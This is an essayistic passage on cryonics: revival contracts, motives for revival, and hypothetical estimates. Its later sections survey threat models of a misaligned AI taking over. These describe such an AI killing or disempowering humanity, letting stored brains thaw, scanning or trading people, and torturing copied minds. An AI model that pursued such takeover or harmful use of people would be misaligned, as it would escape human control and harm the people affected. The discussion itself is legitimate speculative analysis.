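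Alcor's commitment to its members is weak as a legal obligation. Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, which override the agreement where the two conflict, allow Alcor to change the contract on thirty days' written notice to the member, but a preserved member can't read the notice or object. Alcor may also stop preserving someone against their wishes, unless it is guilty of wilful misconduct. It owes members no fiduciary duty (the strict duty of loyalty that a trustee owes), limits its liability to what the member paid or owed, and gives outsiders no rights under the contract. If an heir sues and loses, the member's estate must cover Alcor's costs.

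It is also unclear who could enforce the promise. Biostasis, in *Cryonics, Society*, asks who has promised what to whom when both sides expect to perform much of the contract after one of them has legally died. Mullock and Romanis (2023), in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems*, examine a similar problem in English law, though they discuss failures to preserve people rather than to revive them. They think a dead person's estate could in principle enforce a cryonics contract, but a court would probably award only nominal damages for the lost chance of revival, because that chance is so speculative. It would be less speculative once other people had been revived, but by then the estate would probably have ceased to exist, as estates usually do after distributing their property.

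Alcor (1997) gave its money better protection by setting up a trust, which is now irrevocable. When revival becomes feasible, the trustees must spend whatever revival requires, provided they don't endanger the care of people still in storage. At least three of the five trustees must be relatives or close companions of preserved people, and all five must have signed up for preservation themselves. However, Alcor decides when revival is feasible, and its board elects the trustees. Alcor is also the trust's beneficiary, acting for preserved people because the law considers them dead.

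Harris worried that directors who drew good salaries from the interest on preserved people's money might find it easier to keep studying the revival problem than to revive anyone.

The promise to revive preserved people may depend most on the self-interest of staff who expect to be preserved themselves. They have a reason to keep old promises, because they will want their successors to do the same. A cure for ageing would weaken that reason just as revival was becoming possible.

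### Money, relatives and historians

Some people leave money for their own revival. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) describes trusts that hold a preserved person's wealth until they are revived. Mark House, an Arizona lawyer who has worked with about a hundred people planning for preservation, asks for at least $500,000 so that fees don't drain the trust. If $500,000 grew at 2% a year after inflation, fees and taxes, it would be worth about $3.6 million in a century. Arizona lets a trust run for 500 years and Florida for 1,000.

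The law could change, or the trustee could go out of business, while the person is in storage. Somebody also has to decide whether revival has happened or has proved impossible. Another lawyer often arranges for relatives or the cryonics organisation to receive money in the meantime. This keeps the trust active, but it gives the people best placed to request a revival a financial reason to wait.

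Money is most useful for work that nobody else wants to fund. Merkle expects ordinary medicine to produce most of the necessary nanotechnology, but he thinks cryonicists will probably have to start developing the robots that work in frozen tissue. A superintelligence might design those robots very quickly, but someone would still have to ask for them.

If AI arrives soon, relatives are likely to ask for a preserved person to be revived, because many of the people who knew them will still be alive. If it takes several centuries, everyone who knew them may be dead. Once some people have been revived, they could ask for their own parents, partners and friends. In *We Don't Have To Die* (2021), Hanson suggested that millions of revived people could coordinate to revive each other.

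With only several hundred people in storage, such chains would often be short. If each revived person has an 80% chance of bringing back the next, someone four links along has a 41% chance of being revived, unless another chain also reaches them. Some preserved people have no preserved relatives, and some families oppose cryonics. Mullock and Romanis discuss a 14-year-old English girl who had to go to court because her estranged father objected to her preservation. Such a relative might also object to revival.

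Historians might want to revive preserved people even if nobody who loved them is left. Harris expected historians to prize anyone's memories of the twentieth century, because information about the past will be one of the few things still scarce when machines can make almost anything. Even an obscure person would then have some value, and the supply of such memories could only shrink.

Historical curiosity is a stronger motive for revival if progress is slow and most people who remember the twentieth century have died. If superintelligence arrives in the next few years and cures ageing, billions of them will still be alive to describe it. Historians might also prefer to search brain scans for memories, if that proves possible, rather than revive anyone. If they did want to talk to people, they might revive only a sample.

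### Benevolence and crowding

People might also revive the preserved because they think everyone's life matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for expecting this in *You Only Live Twice* (2008). He wrote that cryonics expresses the belief that human lives have value and that nobody's death should be "part of the plan", along with at least a little hope for the future. As evidence for that hope, he noted that people once accepted slavery and the deaths of infants as part of life, and that people now believe medieval peasants deserved more dignity than the peasants would have thought to ask for. He expected concern for other people to keep growing, and concluded, "I think that the Future will want you to live."

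Yudkowsky did not treat this as certain. He wrote that if he thought humanity was heading for a future in which nobody cared about saving lives, he would try to change its course.

The historical trend is real, but it is weaker evidence about preserved people. Enslaved people could rebel and testify, and infants had parents to grieve for them. A preserved person can't protest, and most of the public doesn't regard them as someone who still needs saving. Believing that medieval peasants deserved better also requires no action from us, while reviving someone would.

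Benevolent people might even decide against revival if, as Harris feared, an ageless population ran short of room and had to restrict births. But he also imagined compromises in which revived people would wake in space colonies, or would grow up again in cloned bodies and gradually regain their memories over twenty years, raised by adults who were not allowed children of their own.

Crowding is a poor reason to leave people in storage at present numbers. Bloomberg Government cites an estimate that about 5,500 people are planning to be preserved, roughly the number of babies born every 22 minutes. Crowding would matter if everyone were preserved. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.9 billion people would enter storage over thirty years, but they would also have billions of living relatives, whom any government would find hard to ignore.

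### Aligned with whom?

These motives belong to different people, so revival depends on whose wishes the AI follows.

An AI that serves everyone's interests seems best for preserved people only if "everyone" includes them. If the AI treats them as unconscious patients, it has a reason to revive anyone who would want it. Being forgotten would matter less, because the AI could search the storage records itself. If it follows the law and counts them as dead, they matter only to the extent that living people want them back. If it tries to create as much happiness as possible, it may decide that making a new happy person takes fewer resources than repairing a preserved one. The AI's designers may settle how it treats preserved people without thinking about cryonics.

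If AI obeys its owners, much depends on whether they sell access to it. If they do, a cryonics organisation or a single devoted relative could pay for a revival, even if the owners had no interest in it. If the owners keep the most powerful systems for themselves, a few people would decide whether anyone is revived. Some of them may be sympathetic to the idea. Bloomberg Government lists Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Larry Page, a founder of Google, among the wealthy people who have pledged money to companies fighting ageing and death. But people who want to live longer may not want to revive strangers, and an owner whom AI has cured of ageing would no longer have a personal need for preservation to work.

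If an AI follows the majority, preserved people will have no votes and few supporters. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Cryonics*, a podcast conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson estimates that perhaps 4,000 people have ever signed up for cryonics, despite half a century of publicity. He adds that many people close to them, especially spouses, are hostile to the idea. Callard suggests that people work hard to accept death and resent being offered hope. If she is right, the hostility might fade once nobody has to die of old age, or it might get worse because most families would have lost people who were not preserved. Harris thought democracies tended to suppress anything that not everyone could have.

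Most voters would probably be indifferent to revival, so much would depend on the default rule. If anyone may revive a preserved person unless the majority forbids it, indifference wouldn't prevent revival. But if revival needs public money or a special law, indifference could leave people in storage indefinitely. In both cases, it would help if the law stopped counting preserved people as dead, because somebody could then go to court on their behalf.

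### What revival would cost, and Hanson's economy of emulations

If AI and robots do nearly all the work, reviving one more person may cost almost nothing compared with what society produces. A mild wish to revive people would then be enough. The revived person would still need somewhere to live, or computing power if they came back as an emulation, possibly for thousands of years. Those costs would also be small for a rich society with a stable population.

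Hanson has described a future in which they would not be small. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy run by whole brain emulations, or "ems". Ems can be copied cheaply, which drives down wages. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $10, employers will keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down to just over $1. Most ems therefore work most of the time for little more than it costs to run them, though ordinary humans live comfortably at the edges of em society.

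A revived person whose work was worth 50 cents an hour could not pay for their own hardware in this economy. They might not know the language, and all their skills would be out of date. They would also compete with copies of exceptionally productive people, since Hanson expects most ems to descend from a tiny, carefully chosen group. If employers chose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, as a critique at Econlib (2016) argues they would, even fewer preserved people would qualify.

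The outlook is better for people revived early. Hanson (1999) told an email list that he expected the first uploads (his word then for emulations) to be people who had been frozen. He thought their copies had a good chance of gaining a large share of all future wealth by selling their labour. There is some logic to this, because a scan that destroys the brain would kill a living volunteer but might be a preserved person's first chance of returning. The advantage would disappear once employers could scan healthy, highly trained people. It may never exist if AI that isn't based on anyone's brain does the work first. By late 2026 such AI looked much more likely to come first, as nobody had yet emulated even a fly.

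Hanson said that if his scenario came true, revival would be very likely for anyone still frozen. Sceptical readers of his blog replied that struggling ems would feel no obligation to honour ancient contracts, and might prefer to spend the resources on creating new ems. The outcome could depend on money, since low wages don't hurt people who live on investments. A preserved person with a well-funded trust might do well in Hanson's economy, while one without savings would need charity or a job.

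In 2017 Alcor's magazine, *Cryonics*, published a proposal for a kinder alternative, the "Age of Emp" (short for empathy), in which fewer emulations would each live better, without the pressure to earn a living. But a society that keeps its population small so that everyone can live well has to limit newcomers, which raises Harris's worry about crowding again.

### Whether an emulation counts

Hanson hopes to come back as an emulation because he thinks it will be the first feasible route, and he worries that the organisation storing him could fail while he waits for a better one. He says most cryonics customers imagine returning in a familiar human body. The clients of one estate planner in the Bloomberg Government article disagree even more widely about what counts as revival. Some insist on being the same person with all their memories, others would accept a clone, and others would accept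 having no body if a computer ran their mind.

A preserved person can't say which revival methods they would accept, so Merkle wants members to put their wishes in writing while they are alive. He expects a few to refuse any scan that destroys the brain, even if that meant never being revived. Without instructions, a well-meaning organisation must either wait for a method the person may not have needed or use one they may have rejected. Under its agreement with members, Alcor judges whether a revival would be satisfactory.

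Anyone making an estimate should leave out revivals they wouldn't accept. If half of the 13.7% in the invented example came from futures that offered only emulation, someone who thinks an emulation would be merely a copy should use about 7%.

### Does being revived imply a good future?

In *You Only Live Twice*, Yudkowsky argues that a caring future would revive the preserved. One could also argue the reverse, that anyone who is revived has probably woken in a good world, because a bad one wouldn't have revived them. He doesn't claim this in the post, but it is worth testing because, if true, it would make cryonics much less frightening.

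Suppose 80% of futures with aligned AI are kind and 20% are harsh, perhaps because the AI obeys a selfish ruler. Suppose also that a kind society revives a preserved person with probability 0.95 and a harsh one with probability 0.2. The average is 0.8, as in the invented example, and the share of revivals that happen in harsh societies is

> (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 5%

Being revived would be evidence against a harsh society, lowering its probability from 20% to 5%, but only because harsh societies seldom revive anyone. Revival out of a relative's love or a general concern for life suggests that the revived person will be welcome. But a harsh society could also revive people out of curiosity or a need for workers, which don't suggest a welcome. If it did so with probability 0.8, the chance of revival in these futures would rise from 80% to 92%, but 17% of those revivals would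 be into a harsh society.

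## Whether a misaligned AI would keep or revive preserved people

Relatives, historians and cryonics organisations could ask an aligned AI to bring someone back, but a misaligned AI that had taken control would not need to listen to them. In the invented example, people still in storage after an AI catastrophe had only a 5% chance that anyone able to revive them would choose to. The right figure depends mostly on what the AI would want with the preserved people.

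### Why an indifferent AI would probably let them go

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI that cared nothing about humans could burn the biosphere for energy as well as collect the Sun's whole output. Enclosing the Sun to do this would freeze the Earth, even if the AI left the planet alone. People who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take them apart than to guard against that.

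Some of the reasons a misaligned AI might kill living people don't apply to preserved people. Preserved people can't build a rival AI, and a plague meant for the living wouldn't harm them. An AI would also have little reason to use them as fuel, since a brain holds roughly as much chemical energy as a person eats in a day.

A misaligned AI could destroy preserved people by ignoring them. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) says that storage vessels lose about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day. At that rate, a vessel that nobody refilled would be empty in three or four months. A chemically fixed brain would last longer, unless machines cleared the site for something else.

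In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the ease of sparing the Earth isn't enough reason to expect a superintelligence to do it. Optimists sometimes point to how easy this would be, given the size of the solar system. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault could give you $77 if he wanted to, but he probably won't, and his wealth has very little to do with whether he wants to.

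Preserved people would use far less than that. If 500 of them needed 100 watts each for cooling, they would use about 10⁻²² of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about two billionths of a cent. An AI would gain almost nothing by letting them thaw, so even a very weak reason to keep them might be enough, though an indifferent AI would have no such reason.

### Slight concern for humans

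Paul Christiano disputes that a misaligned AI would be completely indifferent to humans. In a comment on Soares's post, he estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he noted that people willingly spend more than that on many things, including respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

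Christiano expects an AI's preferences to form messily, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of this to 50%, but not to 10%. He still thinks an AI takeover has something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly because AIs might fight each other, or might be too weak to win without mass killing. Either kind of conflict would threaten deliveries of the liquid nitrogen that keeps preserved people cold.

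Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths in an AI takeover, gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because somebody else would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that the AIs would have a motive and that it would be enough is roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8). He also gives about a 30% chance of a much stronger motive.

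Others think these numbers are far too high. Soares believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little, and only about 1% for concern that came from training. The reader argued that developers who could instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a good objection to expecting deliberately designed kindness, but it is less convincing against Christiano's suggestion that some concern might arise by accident.

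Another critic questions whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them even a slight share of its resources. If sparing the Earth delayed the AI's expansion enough to lose it one galaxy out of billions, the loss would be a tiny fraction of the total but still a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would spare the Earth only if it valued humanity more than a whole galaxy. This objection mostly doesn't apply to preserved people, because machines could move several hundred brains somewhere safe without delaying anything else.

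Preserved people are much more exposed than living people to one of Greenblatt's reasons why a small motive might fail, which is that the AI might never get around to acting on it. He remarks that people and organisations almost never do a good job of tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, though he thinks AIs might do better. But if humanity is a tiny priority for the AI, the people in a few storage facilities are a tiny part of that priority, and someone has to attend to them before the liquid nitrogen runs out.

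An AI might also care about humans in general without caring about the preserved ones. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he suspects it would build its own improved version of us, which it could do without using any preserved brains.

One reply to Soares proposed a kind of concern that would be more useful to existing people. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect beings that already exist and leave them alone, without any goal of creating more. Preserved people would benefit only if they counted as existing beings, although the law treats them as dead. Even then, being left alone wouldn't help them, because they would need the AI to maintain their storage and eventually revive them, which they couldn't consent to at the time.

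### What permanent disempowerment would mean

Nesov expects that if an AI endorses human welfare even slightly, humanity will survive but be permanently disempowered, with a very small share of the universe's resources. He thinks life within that share could be very good. He argues that people treat farm animals badly because they get something out of them, while a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour and so no practical reason to mistreat anyone. In the discussion of his post, he gave 20% to extinction, 2% to humanity getting a significant part of the universe, and 1% to futures warped in ways that people would reject on reflection. That leaves most of the probability for permanent disempowerment. These figures cover the whole future of AI and do not assume a hostile takeover.

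This is the most promising of these views for preserved people. If disempowered humans could use the AI's technology, a surviving relative might ask for a revival, much as in a good future. Even a tiny share of the universe's resources would easily support a few hundred more people. However, the storage would have to survive the transition, and the AI would have to allow revivals.

Nesov also describes ways of saving humanity that would save fewer individuals. A superintelligence devoting few resources to humanity could let everyone die and later restart the species from genetic data. It could use AIs posing as humans to raise the first generation and Internet archives to restore the culture. Humanity would have a future, but it would not include anyone now alive or cryopreserved.

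Alternatively, the AI might digitise everyone, industrialise the Earth, and restore people when it was more convenient. Greenblatt considered something similar when he estimated how many people an AI would kill, and he didn't count those whose brains it preserved cryonically and later revived. In such a future, the living would join the preserved in storage, and the same decision might bring everyone back, provided the AI included the brains that were already there.

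### Preserved people as data

An AI that didn't care about people might still want the information in their brains. Supporters of preservation with links to Nectome raised this possibility in 2026 but said they didn't put much hope in it. Human minds are products of evolution and a particular history, so an AI interested in its own origins might keep them as historical records. Keeping them would take few resources, and people already in storage might be able to wait a very long time.

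Yudkowsky and Soares are sceptical in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that a superintelligence could do excellent research without anything like curiosity, just as a chess program can win without feeling dedication. If it did value interesting minds, it could probably use the same matter to build more interesting ones than ours. They mostly expect it to just kill us, but they don't rule out that it would keep records or preserve brains "in amber".

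Alexey Turchin is more hopeful. His *Message to Any Future AI* offers the AI around forty arguments for preserving humanity, many in the style of Pascal's wager (a small chance of a huge benefit). One is that humans might be useful in simulations of the past, which could help the AI work out why we see no sign of other civilisations. Turchin argues that keeping humans is worth more to the AI than their atoms are. That could easily be true, since the atoms are worth so little, but the AI could run its simulations with invented people or records of a few real ones.

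Preserved brains would also be some of the worst specimens available, as an Alcor member argued when another LessWrong user worried that misaligned AIs would seek out preserved people. Preservation destroys structure that the AI would have to reconstruct, and during a takeover the AI would have billions of intact, living brains to choose from.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, has two endings. In one, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Robots then scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival" (quoted in *My response to AI 2027*, 2025). The robots might scan cryonically preserved people too. But if the AI already had scans of eight billion people, it might see little value in another 500, which would enlarge the collection by less than one part in ten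 million.

### Kept for trade

The other possibility supporters raised in 2026 is that an AI would keep preserved people to sell them. Even an AI that wanted only to accumulate bitcoin could gain by trading with an alien civilisation too strong to conquer. If that civilisation wanted to meet humans, it might offer matter or energy for them. The preserved people could then wake among aliens, who might treat them kindly.

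In what Yudkowsky and Soares consider the most plausible story of humanity living on after a misaligned AI takes over, the AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends probes to other stars. There it might meet aliens with their own superintelligence, who might buy a copy of the records and run the people in it for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a wild possibility and don't consider it a happy one. In a 2023 comment, Soares called the sale of saved brain-states plausible, but added that he hadn't thought much about the details.

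The reader who gave the AI at most a 10–15% chance of caring about humans assigned 5–10% to trade with aliens, the largest part of the total. For such trade to save humans, many aliens would have to care about the survival of humans in particular and not accept a trillion happy beings elsewhere as a substitute.

A preserved person would need several things to go right:

- The AI keeps that person's brain or a scan of it.
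- It meets a civilisation that it can't simply rob.
- That civilisation wants real humans, and not something the AI could invent more cheaply.
- It buys this person's record and not just a sample of others.
- It gives the person a life.

If each step had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be about 3%. No evidence supports 50% or any other number. The first step probably means a scan, since frozen tissue would accumulate radiation damage during a trip between stars. A scan is also easy to copy, so the AI could sell the same person many times.

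Some people think an AI could benefit from trading with a partner it never meets. For example, a civilisation that has aligned its own AI might want protection in the worlds where it would have failed. It could reward misaligned AIs elsewhere for sparing their makers, by using some of its resources for whatever those AIs want. A misaligned AI that could predict this might spare humans to earn the reward.

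Soares has calculated what the AI could expect under this scheme if each successful civilisation offers a millionth of its resources, only one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, and distance and other factors reduce the amount by another factor of a thousand. The result is a trillionth, which is roughly the share Greenblatt thinks would be needed to keep humanity alive as uploads. Soares doubts that the scheme would work, because civilisations that fail may mostly fail together and the AI would have other offers. One participant in the same discussion gave about a 30% chance that humanity would survive to a substantial extent through some such scheme if no method requiring fewer resources had worked.

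If a distant civilisation rewarded the AI for keeping humanity alive, preserved people would benefit only if the deal covered them too. The civilisation might be satisfied that humanity was still alive and never ask about the few hundred people who were in storage before the takeover.

### Destroyed, stored, scanned or revived

An estimate can be badly wrong if it counts as a success every future in which an AI keeps a brain. Four outcomes are possible for a preserved person.

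| Result | What happens | What could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | The brain decays, or machines reuse its matter | Indifference, war |
| Stored | The AI keeps the brain but never repairs it | Slight concern, hope of a sale |
| Scanned | The AI keeps or searches a record but doesn't run it | Curiosity, hope of a sale |
| Revived | The person wakes and has a life to live | Stronger concern, surviving relatives, a kind buyer |

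A misaligned AI could keep preserved people in storage, or keep scans of them, forever without reviving anyone. Someone in storage could still be revived later, and so could someone whose scan was good enough, but most of the motives discussed here don't require an AI to take that step. An AI that wants a record of evolved minds has it once it has scanned them, and one that hopes to sell people needs only to keep them in saleable condition.

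Jeff Kaufman allowed for this in a spreadsheet version of his list, which had separate entries for nobody being interested in the information in his brain and nobody being interested in running him. A reader asked why the second entry still needed much probability once somebody was interested in the information. Kaufman replied that a future society might be able to extract just what it needed, or might run him only long enough to answer a few questions, without giving him the many extra years of life he wanted from cryonics. He was thinking of a human society, but the point applies at least as well to a misaligned AI, which would have no particular reason to keep running him once he had answered its questions.

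If an AI scans and emulates living people without their consent, Greenblatt counts them as dead unless they would be fine with it on reflection. The chance that humans survive as uploads can therefore depend on what they would accept. The written instructions that Merkle recommends would help preserved people only if the AI respected them.

### A value for the estimate

None of these writers gives a probability that a misaligned AI would revive someone already in storage, so any figure has to combine their views on how such an AI would treat living people with guesses about how it would treat preserved ones.

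This example starts with Greenblatt's estimate of a 70% chance that small motives exist and are enough to spare humans from industrial expansion. It then assumes a 20% chance that the AI's concern extends to preserved people, a 40% chance that their storage is still intact when the AI acts on that concern, and a 30% chance that the AI revives them instead of only keeping them. The chance of revival is then 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 1.7%. Starting from the sceptical reader's 15% gives about 0.4%, and someone who thinks Soares is right about indifference should use a number very close to zero. Trade and curiosity might add another percentage point for people who take them seriously.

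The arguments therefore support a chance of revival between zero and about 3%, assuming the information in the brain survived preservation. The invented example falls well within this range, since it multiplied 0.2 for storage, 0.9 for technology and 0.05 for the choice to revive to get 0.9%. Someone who shared Nesov's expectations and thought disempowered humans would be free to request revivals might reasonably estimate 10%.

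Even that would not change the example's overall estimate much. The bad AI future had a 30% chance and the information had a 40% chance of being preserved, so each extra percentage point in the chance of revival by a misaligned AI adds 0.12 percentage points to the total.

| Chance of revival in the bad AI future | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.6% |
| 0.9% | 13.7% |
| 3% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 14.8% |

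Raising this estimate from 0% to 3% has about the same effect as shifting 1.5 percentage points of probability from the bad AI future to the good one. Few people know their own probability of catastrophe that precisely, so they would gain little by refining this estimate first.

The chance of revival by a misaligned AI matters more to someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. With a 95% chance of the bad AI future, the other two futures together contribute only about 1 percentage point to the overall estimate. A 3% chance of revival by a misaligned AI would then add 1.1 points, more than half of the new total.

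## Whether revival by indifferent or hostile agents could be worse than staying dead

A chance of revival by a misaligned AI is good only if the revived person would be glad to be alive. An agent that revives people for its own purposes need not give them lives worth living.

### The argument that there is nothing to lose

Robert Ettinger thought the worst that could happen to a preserved person was to stay dead, while with good luck they would wake to a long life in a golden age. He wrote in *The Prospect of Immortality* that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave", even for people with doubts about future science. The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics: Traps and Transformations*, calls this the standard argument for cryonics. It is still popular, and Story cites the anthropologist Tiffany Romain, who found this "why not?" approach circulating widely among cryonicists,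 and the bioethicist David Shaw, who likens it to Pascal's wager because the possible benefit is "virtually infinite".

The claim is that signing up for cryonics weakly dominates refusing, in the game-theoretic sense that it is at least as good however things turn out and better in at least one case.

| What happens to the preserved person | Compared with refusing preservation |
|---|---|
| Nobody revives them | No worse |
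| They wake to a good life | Better |
| They wake to a life worse than death | Worse |

Ettinger's argument covers only the first two rows. If those were the only possibilities, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a good life would be reason enough to sign up, and nobody would need to estimate any probabilities. That would help cryonicists, who have no good probabilities to offer. But the third row, however unlikely, means that signing up could turn out worse than not signing up, so it is no longer the dominant choice.

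Strictly speaking, the price also defeats the argument that people have nothing to lose by trying cryonics, since a person who pays and never wakes has lost the money. Some people also upset their families, or choose to die earlier so that the procedure can start in better conditions. Supporters treat these losses as trivial, like paying a few dollars for a real chance of winning trillions. Story does not dispute this, because he thinks the argument fails even if preservation is free.

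### Traps and transformations

Story defines a trap as a situation in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person cannot end it. Many patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression are already in one, as are prisoners being slowly tortured to death. A preserved person could wake in a trap because they have little say over who will hold them decades from now or the conditions of their revival.

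Story doesn't count every imaginable horror. He thinks we can ignore the possibility that we live in a computer simulation whose makers plan to punish cryonicists with billions of years of agony, because no evidence supports it. He also doesn't count a failed revival that causes a few minutes of pain and confusion before final death, because it is hardly different from never waking.

Story describes two other cases. In one, future humans or superintelligent AIs keep a revived person alive for agonising research because the person is a rare source of knowledge about the past. In the other, a company runs the person's mind in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed and won't let its profitable residents end their lives. The company runs this world for 50 years, which the person experiences as 500,000 years of unbearable tedium. He takes both possibilities seriously because people already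 harm others when it suits them, and companies already run virtual worlds that some users find tedious.

This is enough to refute the claim that cryonics carries no risk, even without a probability. But weak dominance is so demanding that the punishing simulators would also violate it. Story sets them aside as too improbable to matter in practice. His own examples therefore matter in practice only if they are more probable than the simulators, and he doesn't say how probable they are.

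Ettinger said that revived people who hated the future could kill themselves or be frozen again, but someone in a trap could do neither. Story adds that suicide is hard to carry out, so a revived person could be worse off than dead for a long time even without being in a trap.

Another common answer is that a society advanced enough to revive people would be too decent to trap them. Story replies that nobody can know this, and that traps don't require bad intentions. A virtual world might ban suicide for reasons that make sense for nearly all its residents, but the ban could still be disastrous for the few from the twenty-first century.

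His second objection applies even to revivals that aren't traps. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it both teaches people what something is like and changes what they care about. Having a first child is a standard example, because people can't know beforehand what being a parent is like, and becoming one changes their goals. Story thinks life in the distant future would probably be transformative too. Someone from 400 BCE could not confidently judge whether living in the present-day United States would be good for them, because they would know too little about it and moving there would change the preferences they were using to judge. Story's point is that nobody can now say with confidence whether revival would be good or bad for them, not that revived people would find it hard to adapt.

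That is a problem for anyone who multiplies a probability of revival by the value of the revived life. The problem may be smaller if people are revived soon, while their friends are still alive, though superintelligence could make 2050 very strange. But a healthy 30-year-old who lives to see superintelligence will go through much the same transformation without being cryopreserved, and few people would conclude that this person has no good reason to want to live that long.

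Story concludes only that cryonics is not a good, no-risk bet. He thinks it could still be a good risky bet, but supporters would first have to show that traps are unlikely compared with good revivals. He doubts that anyone can do this yet. He accepts that people can rationally choose cryonics out of curiosity about the future, which ethnographers say is a common motive. He had gone further in *Cryonics: The Trap Objection* (2022), where he called refusing preservation "arguably the safer and better option". Refusing is certainly safer, but he doesn't give the numbers needed to judge whether it is better.

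### Why anyone would trap a revived person

An agent that doesn't care about preserved people might still find them useful. *Survey*, a LessWrong thread that collected the worst plausible stories in which cryonics works, includes one about scientists who can't get ethical approval for experiments on living minds, so they use old frozen brains that the law doesn't protect. They copy one person's mind millions of times, run the copies through repeated unpleasant experiments, and reset them each time, much as biologists use HeLa cells, which descend from a tumour sample that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks in 1951 without asking her. This legal loophole already exists, because the law counts preserved people as dead.

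Copies could also do unpaid work, especially in an economy of emulations like the one Hanson describes. In *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant imagined scans that anybody could download. Children would run them while learning to program, and search companies would make them read every page on the internet. An AI that kept people to trade them might also threaten to hurt them if it met someone who would make concessions to protect them.

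Not all copies would suffer, though. A survey participant pointed out that if running them were cheap and legal, some people would run a few in pleasant surroundings out of pity, and some experiments would be about pleasure.

People in power might also hurt revived people on purpose. The survey gives the example of a rich sadist who might find preserved brains easier to obtain than living victims. Another worry was punishment, since some people today might like to see a slaveholder tortured, and a future society might feel the same way about people who ate meat. Dictators have also tortured people on a large scale, but one participant thought brutal regimes tend to have weak economies and would be unlikely to win a race to build advanced AI.

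A nearly aligned AI could be dangerous in a different way, because it would try to revive preserved people, whereas an indifferent AI would probably let them thaw. In one of the survey's stories, an AI has learned that death is bad and human life is valuable, but it gives too little weight to suffering and personal choice. It makes millions of copies of each person and keeps them alive with as few resources as possible, so they endure billions of years of boredom. In another, the AI takes the world's religions too seriously and builds a hell for sinners.

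Well-meaning people could also create a trap by attempting revival before they know how. The survey's author describes a slightly obsessive scientist who wakes "some semblance" of a preserved person and tinkers with it through a thousand subjective years of delirium before giving up. Max Harms, in *Nectome* (2026), writes that if researchers develop an experimental revival technique, a volunteer will need to go first. Harms suggests that people who can't afford Nectome's price might ask about donating their bodies for experiments. People who take this cheapest route into storage could therefore face the greatest risk of a botched revival.

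The survey offers a guess that the obsessive scientist is 10 to 100 times as likely as the sadist, but that some people might consider the sadist more than 100 times as bad. For those people, the sadist accounts for more of the expected harm than the scientist does.

### Whether such agents would bother with preserved people

Several participants in *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* doubted that an indifferent or hostile agent would bother to revive anyone. A misaligned AI would probably have other uses for the atoms, and anyone who needed minds for unpleasant work could build new ones that didn't object or suffer. This argument is convincing for labour, since a person from the 2020s would be poorly suited to the work, but less so for experiments, because a researcher might specifically want a human from that period. It doesn't apply to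 agents who want to punish people or are trying to help them.

Some cryonicists add that storage protects people from ordinary dystopias. In a world of constant war, preserved people would thaw long before anyone learned to revive them. Aldehyde fixation weakens this protection, which makes both good and bad revivals more likely.

A harsh society that stayed orderly could still revive people out of curiosity. An elite that valued them as specimens would worry less about side effects such as brain damage, as long as the specimens remained useful.

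In *annabelle's shortform*, an Alcor member told annabelle that an agent looking for victims could use living people instead of preserved ones. annabelle replied that living people, unlike preserved ones, could still choose death if there were a delay between an AI announcing that it would upload people and doing so. The Alcor member agreed that preserved people are much less able to respond to events, but thought it would be astonishing for a superintelligence to give a warning that let people frustrate its plans.

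Both compared preserved people with living ones. A person deciding whether to sign up needs to compare being in storage with being dead, and the dead are much harder to harm. If an AI mistreated everyone it could find, the suffering of the living would not help someone in storage. A supply of living victims makes it less likely that anyone would seek out preserved people, but doesn't rule it out.

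### Whether refusing preservation avoids the danger

Andy McKenzie, who worked on the surveys of neuroscientists and physicians, accepts that a malevolent AI might forcibly upload people and make them suffer, but he doesn't see why it would do this only to preserved people. He thinks the worry is mostly a general argument against life extension, medicine and having children. A malaria drug, for example, also keeps people alive whom such an AI could harm.

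This is a fair test of consistency. Someone who rejects cryonics only because of traps should be at least slightly less enthusiastic about anything else that helps people live until superintelligence arrives. But traps are a weaker objection to some of these things than to cryonics. A child who survives malaria may have decades of ordinary life before then, and those years are worth having whatever comes later. All the benefits of preservation come after somebody has learned to repair or copy brains, which is also when the worst traps become possible. The difference shrinks the sooner superintelligence arrives. If it were a year away, most of the life that any medicine could offer a child would come after it, and McKenzie would be nearly right.

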